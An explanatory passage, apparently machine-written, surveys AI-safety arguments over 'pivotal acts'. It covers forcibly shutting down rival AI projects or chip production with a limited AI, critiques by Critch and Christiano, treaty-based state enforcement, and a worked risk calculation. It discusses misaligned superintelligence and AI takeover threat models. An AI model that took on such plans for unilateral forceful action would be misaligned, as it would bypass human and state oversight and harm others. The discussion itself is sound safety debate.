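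Participants in the *Launch a nuclear weapon* discussion disagreed about whether ten extra years would count as pivotal. One said the world would be different after a ten-year setback to chip production, but not obviously better. Another said that if AI was otherwise going to kill everyone within six months to two years, ten years would give people 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment. The calculation for the five-year delay supports the second view only if people use the time well.

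Andrew Critch (2022), an AI researcher, argues in *Pivotal act intentions* that planning a pivotal act, such as shutting down every other AI project by force, does harm long before anyone can carry it out. He expects a team with this intention to get along badly and be hard to manage. If the team obtains a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before their competitors can stop them or defend themselves, and their haste may increase the risk.

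A commenter on the same post added that destroying the world's AI chips once would not be enough, because people would make more. To prevent that without causing society to collapse, the group would probably have to become the government or persuade existing governments to cooperate. An AI that could do all this safely might be almost as hard to build as a fully aligned superintelligence, although a pivotal act was attractive because it would need only a limited AI.

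State action avoids some of these problems. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* distinguishes violence that people can predict and avoid, such as a well-run state's enforcement of its laws, from violence that they cannot. Under a treaty, everyone would know in advance which projects governments would shut down. Rivals would have no warning of a company's secret plan to disable them, and they might attack first if they discovered it. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal also relies on governments, though he would have them enforce it even at the risk of war.

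Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that no single act needs to be pivotal. Aligned AI systems could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and compete for the resources that a misaligned AI would need to grow. Critch likewise recommended in a later post that many people and institutions bring about the change through many separate acts. Carlsmith agrees and calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

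Suppose the total risk is 20%, and each of ten improvements removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Together they reduce the total risk to about 7%. A single act that removed all the risk if it worked would need a 65% chance of success to match that reduction on average, even if failure did no harm.

But this assumes that every improvement reduces every part of the risk. *The Compendium* (Connor Leahy and colleagues, 2024) objects that step-by-step plans assume somebody will solve alignment along the way. Suppose that 15 of the 20 percentage points come from a superintelligence that nobody knows how to align, and that better security, forecasting and institutions reduce only the other five. The ten improvements then leave a total risk of nearly 17%.

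The objection doesn't make a single decisive act any easier, since an AI that could carry one out would need to be trustworthy too. But it means that people who prefer many small improvements should decide in advance what to do if time runs out before anyone solves alignment. Under Plan A, governments would try to extend the pause. A company with a lead of a few months would have to choose between handing over to AI systems it did not fully trust and letting its rivals overtake it.
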